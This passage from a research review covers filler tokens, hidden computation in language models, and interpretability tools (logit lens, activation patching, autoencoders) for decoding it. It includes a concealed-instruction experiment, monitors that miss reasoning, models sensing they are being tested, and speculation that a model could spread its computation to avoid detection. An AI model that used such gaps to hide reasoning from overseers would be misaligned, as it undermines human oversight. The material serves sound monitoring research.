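| Opus 4.5 | Competition maths | 45.2 | 51.0 | +5.8 | Greenblatt |
| Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 | +11.9 | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nested arithmetic | 43.2 | 56.8 | +13.6 | Greenblatt |
| GPT-4o | Nested arithmetic | 15.0 | 14.2 | −0.8 | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | Nested arithmetic | 16.7 | 18.0 | +1.3 | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop facts | 18 | 34 | +16 | Greenblatt |
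| Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 | +10.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Opus 4.6 | Nested arithmetic | 61.7 | 91.7 | +30.0 (unreliable) | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplication | 70.6 | 77.9 | +7.3 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 34.5 | 32.7 | −1.8 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Multiplication | 42.2 | 39.2 | −3.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |
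| DeepSeek V3 | Fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | +18 | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | +29.9 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Equations (easier version) | 18.4 | 36.4 | +18.0 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | Equations | 31 | 46 | +15 | Brauer and colleagues |

Kimi K2.5 also benefited from filler it wrote itself. Brauer and colleagues showed it examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It followed the format in 71 percent of 1,300 attempts. Most of the others skipped the dots, and only 1 percent contained written reasoning. Among the attempts that followed the format, accuracy on the equations was 28.7 percent without filler, 39.2 percent after 25 dots and 45.8 percent after a count to 25. Excluding the other attempts could bias these figures somewhat, but the gain from counting is almost the same as with filler the researchers supplied.

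### The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6

In their abstract, Baherwani and colleagues say the largest improvement was 13 points, but their comparison of models lists a 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. They caution readers about the 30-point figure because of how they had to collect it.

With filler, Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning in roughly 90 percent of its replies. The researchers discarded those replies, so the 91.7 percent accuracy describes only the remaining tenth, which probably answered the easiest problems. As a control for Opus 4.5, they wrote the start of the answer themselves, but Anthropic's interface does not allow this for Opus 4.6.

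The same problem affected the baseline to a lesser degree. Judging by the reported margins of error, about 410 of the 1,000 answers counted without filler and only about 80 with it, so the two scores cover different sets of problems. In another configuration, where the model wrote out reasoning in 68 percent of its replies instead of 90 percent, its accuracy was 80.8 percent. The effect of filler on Opus 4.6's arithmetic could be close to the 11 points found for Opus 4.5, but these data are not enough to establish that. The margins of error suggest that nearly all the multiplication answers counted, so the model's 7.1-point gain on multiplication is more credible.

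GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 percent on the arithmetic and 98.5 percent on the multiplication without filler, so there was almost no room for improvement. The same warning applies to these scores. Measuring the effect of filler in newer models, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, will probably require harder problems.

### Whether extra room explains the gains

The simplest explanation is that filler gives the model more positions at which to work on the question. This fits the finding by Brauer and colleagues that filler placed before the question does not help. If so, more filler should also help more, at least up to a point. In Greenblatt's arithmetic tests, Opus 4.5 scored 46.8 percent without filler, 56.5 percent with a count to 30 and 58.7 percent with a count to 100. Accuracy then fell to 57.5 percent at 300 and 55.5 percent at 1,000. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 followed a similar curve. Extra positions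 alone do not predict the decline, but very long filler may distract a model or be unlike anything in its training data.

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested another explanation. The prompt said that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, and this might have signalled that a correct answer was especially important. Greenblatt tested the idea on Opus 4.5 with the competition problems, where the baseline was 45.2 percent:

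- With the original wording and a count to 300, accuracy was 51.1 percent.
- With the count but no explanation of it, accuracy was 50.4 percent.
- With a prompt that called the numbers "distractor tokens", accuracy was 51.1 percent.
- With a prompt that promised filler but did not include any, accuracy was 45.8 percent.

The gain therefore came from the tokens, not the description of them. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that removing the hint about filler barely changed Opus 4.5's performance on multiplication. These checks do not rule out that the tokens themselves act as a cue.

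Opus 4.5 scored 50 or 51 percent on the competition problems whether the filler was a count, a row of dots or 300 words of dummy Latin text. This is consistent with filler only supplying room for computation, but other results fit that explanation less well. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, animal names and US states, and found that random tokens helped Opus 4.5 with arithmetic but not with multiplication. The order of the tokens can also matter. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled a count or the alphabet, DeepSeek V3 lost about ten of the 18 points it had gained on a task of adding a number to a fact.

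The results for Qwen3-235B are even harder to explain by extra room for computation alone. On multiplication, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples. With ten examples, the kinds of filler that had done the most harm gave the best results, and some that had helped gave the worst. At one filler length, only four of the 17 kinds raised accuracy without examples, while all 17 did with ten. The number of extra positions was about the same in each case. Some tokens could provide more usable room than others, because a token's identity affects the activations at its position, but that would not explain why their ranking reversed when examples were added, so the examples must change how the model treats the filler.

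Filler can also change a score by disrupting the format of the answer. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 percent of multiplication problems right with ten examples and no filler. With animal or fruit names as filler, it scored close to zero because it wrote at great length instead of giving short answers. Filler that was only one-quarter animal names had the same effect. Something similar may explain why Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Greenblatt's arithmetic fell from 53.2 to 31.8 percent with filler but rose to 68.3 percent with repeats. The scoring method counted any reply with reasoning as wrong, and the Gemini models reasoned much more often in some filler settings. Filler might also raise a score without improving the calculation, by making a model stick to the required format.

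The most direct evidence against the idea that filler gives a model extra room to compute is that Qwen3-235B kept its small gain on multiplication when its filler positions could not attend to the question. In one such test, with ten worked examples and random numbers as filler, accuracy was 64.3 percent without filler, 66.4 percent with it, and 68.4 percent when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text. The gain therefore did not come from work on the question at the filler positions. As possible causes, they point to changes in attention and position, and to a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues that attributed gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in a model's activations and reproduced those gains by altering the activations directly.

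These gains were only a few points, in a model that doesn't reliably benefit from filler. Outside researchers can't run the same test on Opus 4.5 or Gemini. Evidence from DeepSeek V3's activations indicates that its filler positions hold results specific to the question. Cues and attention shifts probably account for some of the small gains, and extra room probably accounts for much of the larger ones, but nobody has measured the share of each.

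Even if the extra space matters, accuracy alone doesn't show how a model uses it. A reader of the Redwood Research blog proposed that the model makes many unreliable attempts in parallel and takes a kind of majority vote, with more space allowing more attempts. Sachan had made a similar guess about addition in 2023. Greenblatt first described the results as basic "meta-cognition", meaning that the model has some control over what it computes at each position. When readers questioned this, he agreed that a simpler process could produce the same gains and that he should have worded the claim more cautiously.

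### Why DeepSeek V3 gains on one task but not another

With filler tokens, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 16.7 to 18.0 percent on nested arithmetic but nearly doubled its score on systems of equations. Sample size cannot explain the difference, since a 30-point effect would be obvious in a few hundred problems. The prompts were also similar, as both included worked examples and put the filler between the problem and the word "Answer:".

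A low starting score might also explain why filler fails to help, since a model that can hardly do a task may have nothing for filler to improve. Qwen3.5-397B solved under 1 percent of the nested arithmetic problems in one test, and no filler helped. But Kimi K2 began at 18.4 percent on its version of the equations and reached 36.4 percent with filler, while DeepSeek V3.2, a later version of V3, began at 34.5 percent on nested arithmetic and gained nothing. This second null result also makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

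The difference must then lie mostly in the tasks. The sample expression above needs five steps in sequence and a typical system of equations needs four, so length alone does not explain the difference. The individual steps are harder in the nested arithmetic, where the model may have to multiply −35 by 23 and then divide by 30. In the equations, it only doubles or triples a number and then adds or subtracts another. If the model often gets a single step wrong, additional positions may not help it get the whole chain right.

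The order of the information may also matter. The equations come as a list of definitions, some of them irrelevant, followed by the variable to find. Because of the causal mask, the model cannot pick out the relevant definitions as it reads them. Without filler, it has only the last few tokens in which to find them and do the calculation. In nested arithmetic, by contrast, it can start on the inner brackets as soon as it has read them, so the problem already provides useful positions for computation. Pfau and colleagues built one of their training tasks on the same principle, with the key to the problem in its last token. Neither study of DeepSeek tested this explanation. Researchers could do so by naming the variable before the definitions and checking whether filler helps less.

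### A hidden check during multiplication

Because a higher score on a maths problem is harmless in itself, Baherwani and colleagues tested whether filler could help a model follow a second instruction while it did the main task. In the system prompt, they instructed Opus 4.5 to multiply two four-digit numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. The model had to work out whether the product was odd before writing any of it.

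Opus 4.5 replied "N/A" to 33.5 percent of the problems with an odd product without filler, and to 44.5 percent with a count to 100 as filler. Its accuracy on the problems it answered with a number did not fall. Filler gave no significant improvement on two harder rules. Opus 4.5 followed one of these, which applied when the product left a remainder of 2 after division by 3, in 8.7 percent of cases without filler and 10.0 percent with it.

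Without filler, Qwen3-235B never replied "N/A". After writing its own count, it replied "N/A" for 98.8 percent of the odd products, but its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 69.4 to 52.1 percent. It seems to have followed the second instruction, to reply "N/A" for odd products, at the expense of the first.

A monitor that read only the count could not tell that either model was checking the product. But the researchers had written the rule into the prompt and the "N/A" appeared in the reply, so a monitor could have read both. They present the result as evidence of a capability, not of a model evading a monitor in a realistic case. The check was also very easy, since a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit, and Opus 4.5 still missed more than half of the cases with filler.

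## What the activations at filler positions contain

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can record its activations at the filler dots and search them for the intermediate steps that a monitor can't see in the dots themselves. Brauer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and recovered most of the intermediate results on four simple kinds of problem.

### Numbers underneath the dots in a small model

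Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had already tried this on a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters, trained on 3SUM with seven inputs of three digits each. As in the experiments by Pfau and colleagues, half of the training sequences contained written reasoning and half contained filler.

Bharadwaj used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step, converting a vector into token scores, to the vectors from earlier layers. In the first two layers, the top tokens at the filler positions were mostly numbers from the problem and its intermediate steps. Dots began to appear in the third layer. By the fourth, the dot ranked first and a number often ranked second. Bharadwaj then made the model write the highest-ranked token that was not a dot. According to his blog post, the model's final "True" or "False" answers all stayed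 the same.

Unchanged answers do not show that the recovered numbers were correct steps. Results from Pfau and colleagues suggest that such a model can solve seven three-digit inputs without filler. Half of the training data also had written numbers where the other half had dots, so the second-ranked numbers may partly reflect uncertainty about which kind of sequence the model was completing.

A commenter on the post *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought* objected that, because each dot replaced one written token, training gave the model no reason to change its calculation or make it harder to read. The commenter suggested tougher tests, such as using fewer filler tokens than reasoning tokens, or penalising the model whenever a second model could work out the answer from the filler tokens.

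### Two atomic numbers and their sum

In one task, Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The model has to recall both numbers and then add them to get 80.

They put ten dots after each question and applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. Looking only at number tokens, they counted how often the top one was exactly the number they were looking for. DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 questions correctly, and for those questions the clearest readings were as follows:

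| Number | Position of the clearest reading | Layer | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The position that produces the answer | 59 | 88.5% |

The first atomic number was clearest at the start of the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. The causal mask does not require this order for the two atomic numbers, since the question names both elements before the filler begins. Without filler, the sum was still easy to read at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were harder to read and did not follow this pattern.

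Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern, as did DeepSeek V3 when the filler was longer or was a count instead of dots. Most of these measurements come from versions of the models compressed to 4-bit weights. In a more precise version of DeepSeek V3, the peaks were at the same positions except for the second number's, which came four positions later.

When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, the activations usually still contained both atomic numbers but not their sum. Pooled over all filler positions, the correct sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7 percent of correctly answered questions and 2.0 percent of the others. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had recalled the atomic numbers but failed to add them. The missing sum is expected, because a model about to output a wrong number is unlikely to represent the right one strongly. The presence of both atomic numbers is more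 informative, because it rules out a failure of recall in many cases. On a task about capital cities, however, the city's name was harder to find when the answer was wrong, so the model had sometimes failed to recall it.

The researchers measured attention on an easier task, adding a given number to a single fact, to see how information could reach the answer. At layer 40, 15.8 percent of the answer position's attention went to the question when there was no filler. With filler, this fell to 3 or 4 percent, while 13 percent went to the filler with ten dots and 18 percent with 100. In the middle layers, 5 to 12 percent of the filler positions' attention went to the question, and later filler positions also attended to earlier ones. Most of the remaining attention went to the instructions and worked examples.

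This attention pattern is consistent with information passing from the question to the filler to the answer, but attention weights show only which positions the model reads from. Some positions in language models receive attention without passing on anything useful. Testing whether the answer depends on the dots requires changing the activations at those positions.

### Moving the dots from one question to another

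Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run to see how the output changes. Brauer and colleagues patched the keys and values in the KV cache.

Suppose the model has to add 62 to the atomic number of silicon (14), so the answer is 76. A second run, the donor, adds 62 to the age at which Mozart died (35), so its answer is 97. The researchers would copy the donor's keys and values at the filler positions into the silicon run and change nothing else. If the answer depends on what the filler positions contain, 97 should become more likely.

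They ran this test on 500 such pairs, with 100 dots as filler. The donor's answer rose from 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13 percent of all cases, and in 22 percent of those where the donor had been right and the other run wrong. The effect was larger with longer filler.

The transplant was also tested on systems of equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate number instead of recalling it. Over 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7 percent of cases, but the new answer was the donor's in only 6.4 percent.

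Damage to the cache could cause wrong answers, but it would not favour the donor's answer. The filler positions therefore carry information about the specific question, and the model uses it. The low rate of full swaps shows that the dots do not determine the answer alone, probably because the answer position can still attend to the original question. The transplants also do not show where the model first worked out each value. It could have recalled silicon's atomic number at the end of the question and used the dots only to store it.

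A further experiment tested whether the layout seen through the lens matters. The researchers took pairs of questions that shared one element and differed in the other, with 50 dots. Including the label, this gave 53 filler positions. They then transplanted either all of them, only those where the lens found the differing number in more than 15 percent of examples, or only the rest:

| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | Places the donor's answer rose | Full swaps |
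|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

A dozen positions account for most of the first number's effect, and a partly different set accounts for most of the second's. The lens therefore identifies positions that matter to the answer, at least on this task.

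### Decoding without knowing what to look for

All these tests require knowing the intermediate numbers in advance, and an overseer would not know them. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, faced a similar problem with a model they fine-tuned to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that turns "Paris" into "Cnevf". At intermediate to late layers, the logit lens often gave the English word that the model was about to write in code. A small language model then turned these readings into legible paragraphs. However, the ROT-13 tokens still carry meaning in disguised form, and Fang and Marks point out that the brief fine-tuning may have left the model's internal English largely intact.

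Brauer and colleagues built a comparable procedure for filler, where the text does not contain even a coded version of the reasoning. It has four stages:

1. Run the model and record the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position across many examples, so that tokens common to every prompt drop out.
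3. Add up the resulting scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what number or thing the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

One of the printed lists begins with the Chinese word for boron and "Neptune", and further down it includes "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ". Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so the list may also contain a trace of the answer.

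The procedure succeeds if the right value is among the top two tokens or the judge's top two guesses. For the sums of atomic numbers, both numbers have to be there. These are the success rates on questions that the models answered correctly, in percent:

| Task | Model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
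| Two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

The better judge raises the range from 35–85 percent to 82–94 percent, but it could be working out the values itself instead of reading them from the list. Three controls on the atomic-number task test this. When the judge received a list from a different question, it almost never found the right pair, so it was not guessing from the type of task. When the researchers removed everything but the numbers from DeepSeek V3's lists, Sonnet's success rate dropped from 82.3 to 36.4 percent, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it dropped to 39.2 percent. For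 Kimi K2, the success rate was 73.1 percent with only the numbers and 28.2 percent with the correct numbers replaced.

Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge uses words such as element names to choose among numbers already in the list. That seems to explain most of the gain. But the judge still found 39 percent of DeepSeek V3's pairs when both numbers were no longer in the list, presumably by using its own knowledge of which atomic number goes with which element. The judged figures therefore partly reflect the judge's knowledge.

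The equations avoid this problem because their variables have nonsense names, which give the judge no clues. In the problem from the start of this report, the calculation starts at 51 and goes through 102, 81, 243 and 164. The value of the variable in the question (81 in this example) was among the top two tokens in 82 percent of problems. It was among the top five in 95 percent, compared with 86 percent for the next product (243), 65 percent for the answer (164) and only 42 percent for the first product (102). When the value of the variable was not the top token, the top token was usually the next step in the same calculation.

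Training a model to reason in writing does not seem to make its filler less readable. Without a judge, both atomic numbers were among the top two tokens for 80.6 percent of correct answers in Kimi K2.5, which had such training. The researchers had suppressed the model's written reasoning, so this result does not show what happens internally when the model is free to reason in writing.

### One pass spread over many positions

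When Brauer and colleagues compared filler with written reasoning on the equations, the filler looked more like the model's ordinary single pass spread over many positions. The atomic-number readings fit this description. The two atomic numbers are clearest at layers 50 and 51 of different positions, so the model can hold the results of both lookups side by side. Filler adds room for this parallel work but doesn't add layers. The sum depends on both results, so it has to come at a later layer, and it is clearest at layer 59 of about 60.

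If the model wrote "74", it could start the addition from the first layer, but when 74 forms at layer 50 of a dot, only the layers above can use it. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the number may form earlier than the layer where it reads most clearly, which would leave more than nine layers for the addition. Even then, the addition would have fewer layers than if the model had written the number.

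A 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues, which Brauer and colleagues cite, supports the idea that results computed in late layers are a problem. The experiment used questions that require two facts in succession, without filler. Copying activations from late layers back into early ones corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers. Writing out a result has a similar effect when the model reads it back, but writing dots does not. This may be why DeepSeek V3 so often recalled both atomic numbers and still failed to add them.

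### Mixed results on Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-235B and did not find a single mechanism that explains its gains from filler. The model's main task was to count the different variables in a short piece of code. Animal names helped a lot as filler, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little, so the researchers looked for the reason.

The order of the filler mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit of using animal names throughout. Putting the Fibonacci numbers first did worse than using Fibonacci numbers alone.

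They then patched activations from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time, across all the filler positions. This is the share of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of filler that each patch closed:

| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gap closed | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

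Baherwani and colleagues infer that the benefit arises in early layers. The high figure at layer 0 should be treated with caution, because a residual stream there contains little more than the token's identity, so the patch is close to putting the animal names back into the prompt. The decline after layer 30 is more informative. A patch can affect the answer only if later positions read the filler above the patched layer, so Qwen probably gets most of the information it uses from the filler between about layers 30 and 70. Patching a single position had no effect.

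They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the model's average activation over the filler. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. At layer 75, the probes were right 70.0 percent of the time with animal names, 54.7 percent with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0 percent without filler. The activations over the animal names therefore contain more information about the answer. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so this does not show that the information caused the better answers.

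The multiplication results were even less clear. As the previous section described, blocking the filler from attending to the question did not remove the gain. With a count as filler and no worked examples, blocking the filler tokens from attending to one another lowered accuracy from 50.8 to 48.1 percent. With random numbers as filler and ten examples, the same change made almost no difference. Without blocking, accuracy in the first setting ranged from 47.2 to 50.8 percent between runs, so differences of this size may be noise.

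These findings do not contradict the ones on DeepSeek V3, because the two groups asked different questions. Brauer and colleagues swapped the problems while keeping the filler fixed, which tests whether the filler positions carry information about a particular problem. To test why some tokens work better than others, Baherwani and colleagues tried different fillers on the same problem. The DeepSeek results do not show that every gain from filler leaves readable steps behind.

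### Reading plans and intentions

An overseer would mostly want to find plans and intentions, which are harder to recognise than atomic numbers. Several methods from 2026 are meant to detect them, but they have mainly been used on ordinary text without filler.

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later. Unlike the logit lens, it does not assume that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every layer. It measures how a small change at a given layer affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, and uses the average to translate the activation before converting it into words.

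In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count, while the lens showed words such as "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway", so a model can hold other content in its activations while it writes numbers. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations sometimes led to malicious behaviour that had not appeared before.

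On DeepSeek V3's atomic numbers, the Jacobian lens found nothing that the logit lens had missed. Brauer and colleagues got the clearest readings at the same layers and positions with both lenses, and the success rates differed by at most two points. The basic Jacobian lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests variants that can identify concepts spanning several tokens.

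Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a model together (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy writes a description z of an activation h, and the other tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and the rebuilt activation ĥ(z), ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², so the description has to contain much of the information in the activation.

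The researchers tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The intervention worked only about half the time, making the model end the second line with "mouse" or "house", and some of the lines were odd. This is evidence that the description captured a plan the model was using.

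The same method indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. No one can check this directly against the model's beliefs, but the descriptions mentioned tests more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

The prose can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that got the general theme right but invented details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only a dynasty. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also reports that such explanations can be incomplete or inaccurate. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that other researchers found about half of the oracle's free-text answers too generic to check.

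A more basic problem is that a tool's explanation may not come from the model's reasoning at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the tool could reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and infer a plausible explanation from that. This is especially likely when the tool starts as a copy of the model it describes, since the two would make similar predictions from the same prompt.

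Under the definition in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor with access to activations can outperform one limited to the transcript only where the activations reveal something that the input does not. One example it gives is an experiment in which activation oracles recovered secrets that fine-tuning had put into a model and that never came up in its conversations. Decoding the filler activations does not yet meet this standard, because anyone who has the question can look up the atomic numbers or solve the equations. It does show that the steps are readable, which an overseer would need in harder cases.

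### What could escape the lens

Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to problems that break down into steps with simple names, such as a number or a city. A goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token, although a judge might infer it from related words. A model could also represent several possibilities with different weights, which a list of tokens would describe poorly. Any method that converts the residual stream into vocabulary words also misses computation in the attention pattern and in directions that don't affect those words.

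The method also requires access to a model's activations, which are not public for Claude, Gemini or GPT models. Outside researchers therefore can't use it to tell whether the gains of Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro come from similar steps. Developers can examine the activations of their own models, as Anthropic does with natural language autoencoders. The procedure for filler would still need adapting for everyday use, because it relies on averages over many prompts in the same format and stores about 50 megabytes of activations per example.

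None of the models in the filler experiments had any reason to hide its steps, but the choice of filler still affected what the procedure could recover. When the filler was ten dots, subtracting the average raised Sonnet's success rate on atomic numbers from 73.8 to 82.4 percent. When the filler was a count to ten, the same step lowered the share of cases in which Haiku had both numbers among its top ten guesses from 90.6 to 79.1 percent. Digits were common to every prompt in that case, so the subtraction also removed some of the signal. A model under pressure to avoid detection might learn to exploit such gaps, or to spread its calculation across so many tokens that none stands out. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether a more sophisticated auditor could still decode that calculation.

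## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

An ordinary chain of thought can help a model through its content, its extra token positions, or both. Researchers test how much the content matters by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### What each alteration can show

| Alteration | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
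| Cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer | The model needed the missing part, for its content or for its positions | The model could already answer without it |
| Insert an error and let the model continue | The model used the altered content, or the odd text threw it off | The model ignored the text, or noticed the error and fixed it |
| Reword the text | The wording carried information, or the new style changed how the model went on | The model did not need anything hidden in the wording |
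| Swap in reasoning from another problem | The model needed relevant content, or the foreign text misled it | The model needed only the positions, or nothing at all |

Deleting part of the written reasoning removes both the words and their token positions, so it can't show whether the model relied on what the words meant or on the extra computation at those positions. Inserting an error changes the content but keeps the positions. If the model then gives the answer that follows from the error, it must have used the content.

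*LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of cutting off the reasoning just before step i as log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), where q is the question, r the full reasoning and a the answer. If the cut lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is about 1.1. Cuts also avoid the risk that an edit disturbs the model because the new step is unnatural, regardless of its content.

### Results from 2023

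Lanham and colleagues cut, corrupted and reworded the reasoning of the same 175-billion-parameter model they used to test filler. Its reasoning averaged four sentences. For the corruption test, another model rewrote one sentence to add a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners own at least four televisions, so the answer is 7.2 percent. When the altered sentence said 20 percent instead of 24, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent.

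These figures give roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the points where the researchers altered the text:

| Task | Accuracy gain from written reasoning | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 15.3 points | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.0 points | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 3.8 points | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.8 points | 2% | 7% |

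On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the model's answer but barely improved its accuracy, so a model can rely on its written reasoning without benefiting much from it.

In the rewording test, a model that had not seen the question paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than a 13-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reliance fell with model size and rose with problem difficulty. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no separate way to see the model's internal reasoning, so they could not tell from an unchanged answer where it came from.

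### Recovery from bad steps

Newer models, trained to reason at length, usually recover from changes to their written reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition maths problems that all nine could solve. They altered the reasoning at five points and sampled eight continuations each time. In most settings, a majority of the continuations nearly always reached the right answer, even after a wrong step, a false fact or the start of an unrelated argument.

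The models repaired their altered reasoning in writing, so their correct final answers do not show that the written reasoning was unnecessary. After a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War was inserted, one model wrote "Wait", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number, and went back to it. Expressions of doubt became more common right after an alteration and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. Unrelated encyclopedia text made the reasoning of one model, QwQ-32B, 167 percent longer.

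Rewording did the most consistent harm, even though the researchers had checked a sample of paraphrases for changes in meaning. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the loss to style. The paraphrases contained about half as many expressions of doubt as normal reasoning, and the models continued in the same confident tone, often stopping sooner. The evidence is correlational, but the change in style could explain why a model fails a paraphrase test even if its reasoning contains no secret code.

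A model with corrupted reasoning might also reach the correct answer by solving the problem again from the question. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. Models, especially larger ones, still sometimes gave the correct answer, so they must have recovered it from the corrupted reasoning.

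Redundancy also limits these tests. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or rewording a single step rarely mattered, probably because the model could recover the answer from other steps. A step can therefore carry useful content even if removing it has no effect.

### Answers that form before the text states them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked when two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settled on an answer. At each point in the reasoning, they used a trained probe to predict the model's eventual choice from the activations so far, interrupted the model with a prompt that forced it to answer, and had a CoT monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge from the text whether the model had indicated an answer yet.

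On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, so zero means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a sizeable mismatch remained on the harder questions.

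In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was given four options for the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was over 90 percent as soon as the question ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

Much of this text was idle: the model needed neither its content nor its token positions. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent, and using the probe's answer, saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. Some of the text did reflect real uncertainty, as steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation were less than half as common in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout.

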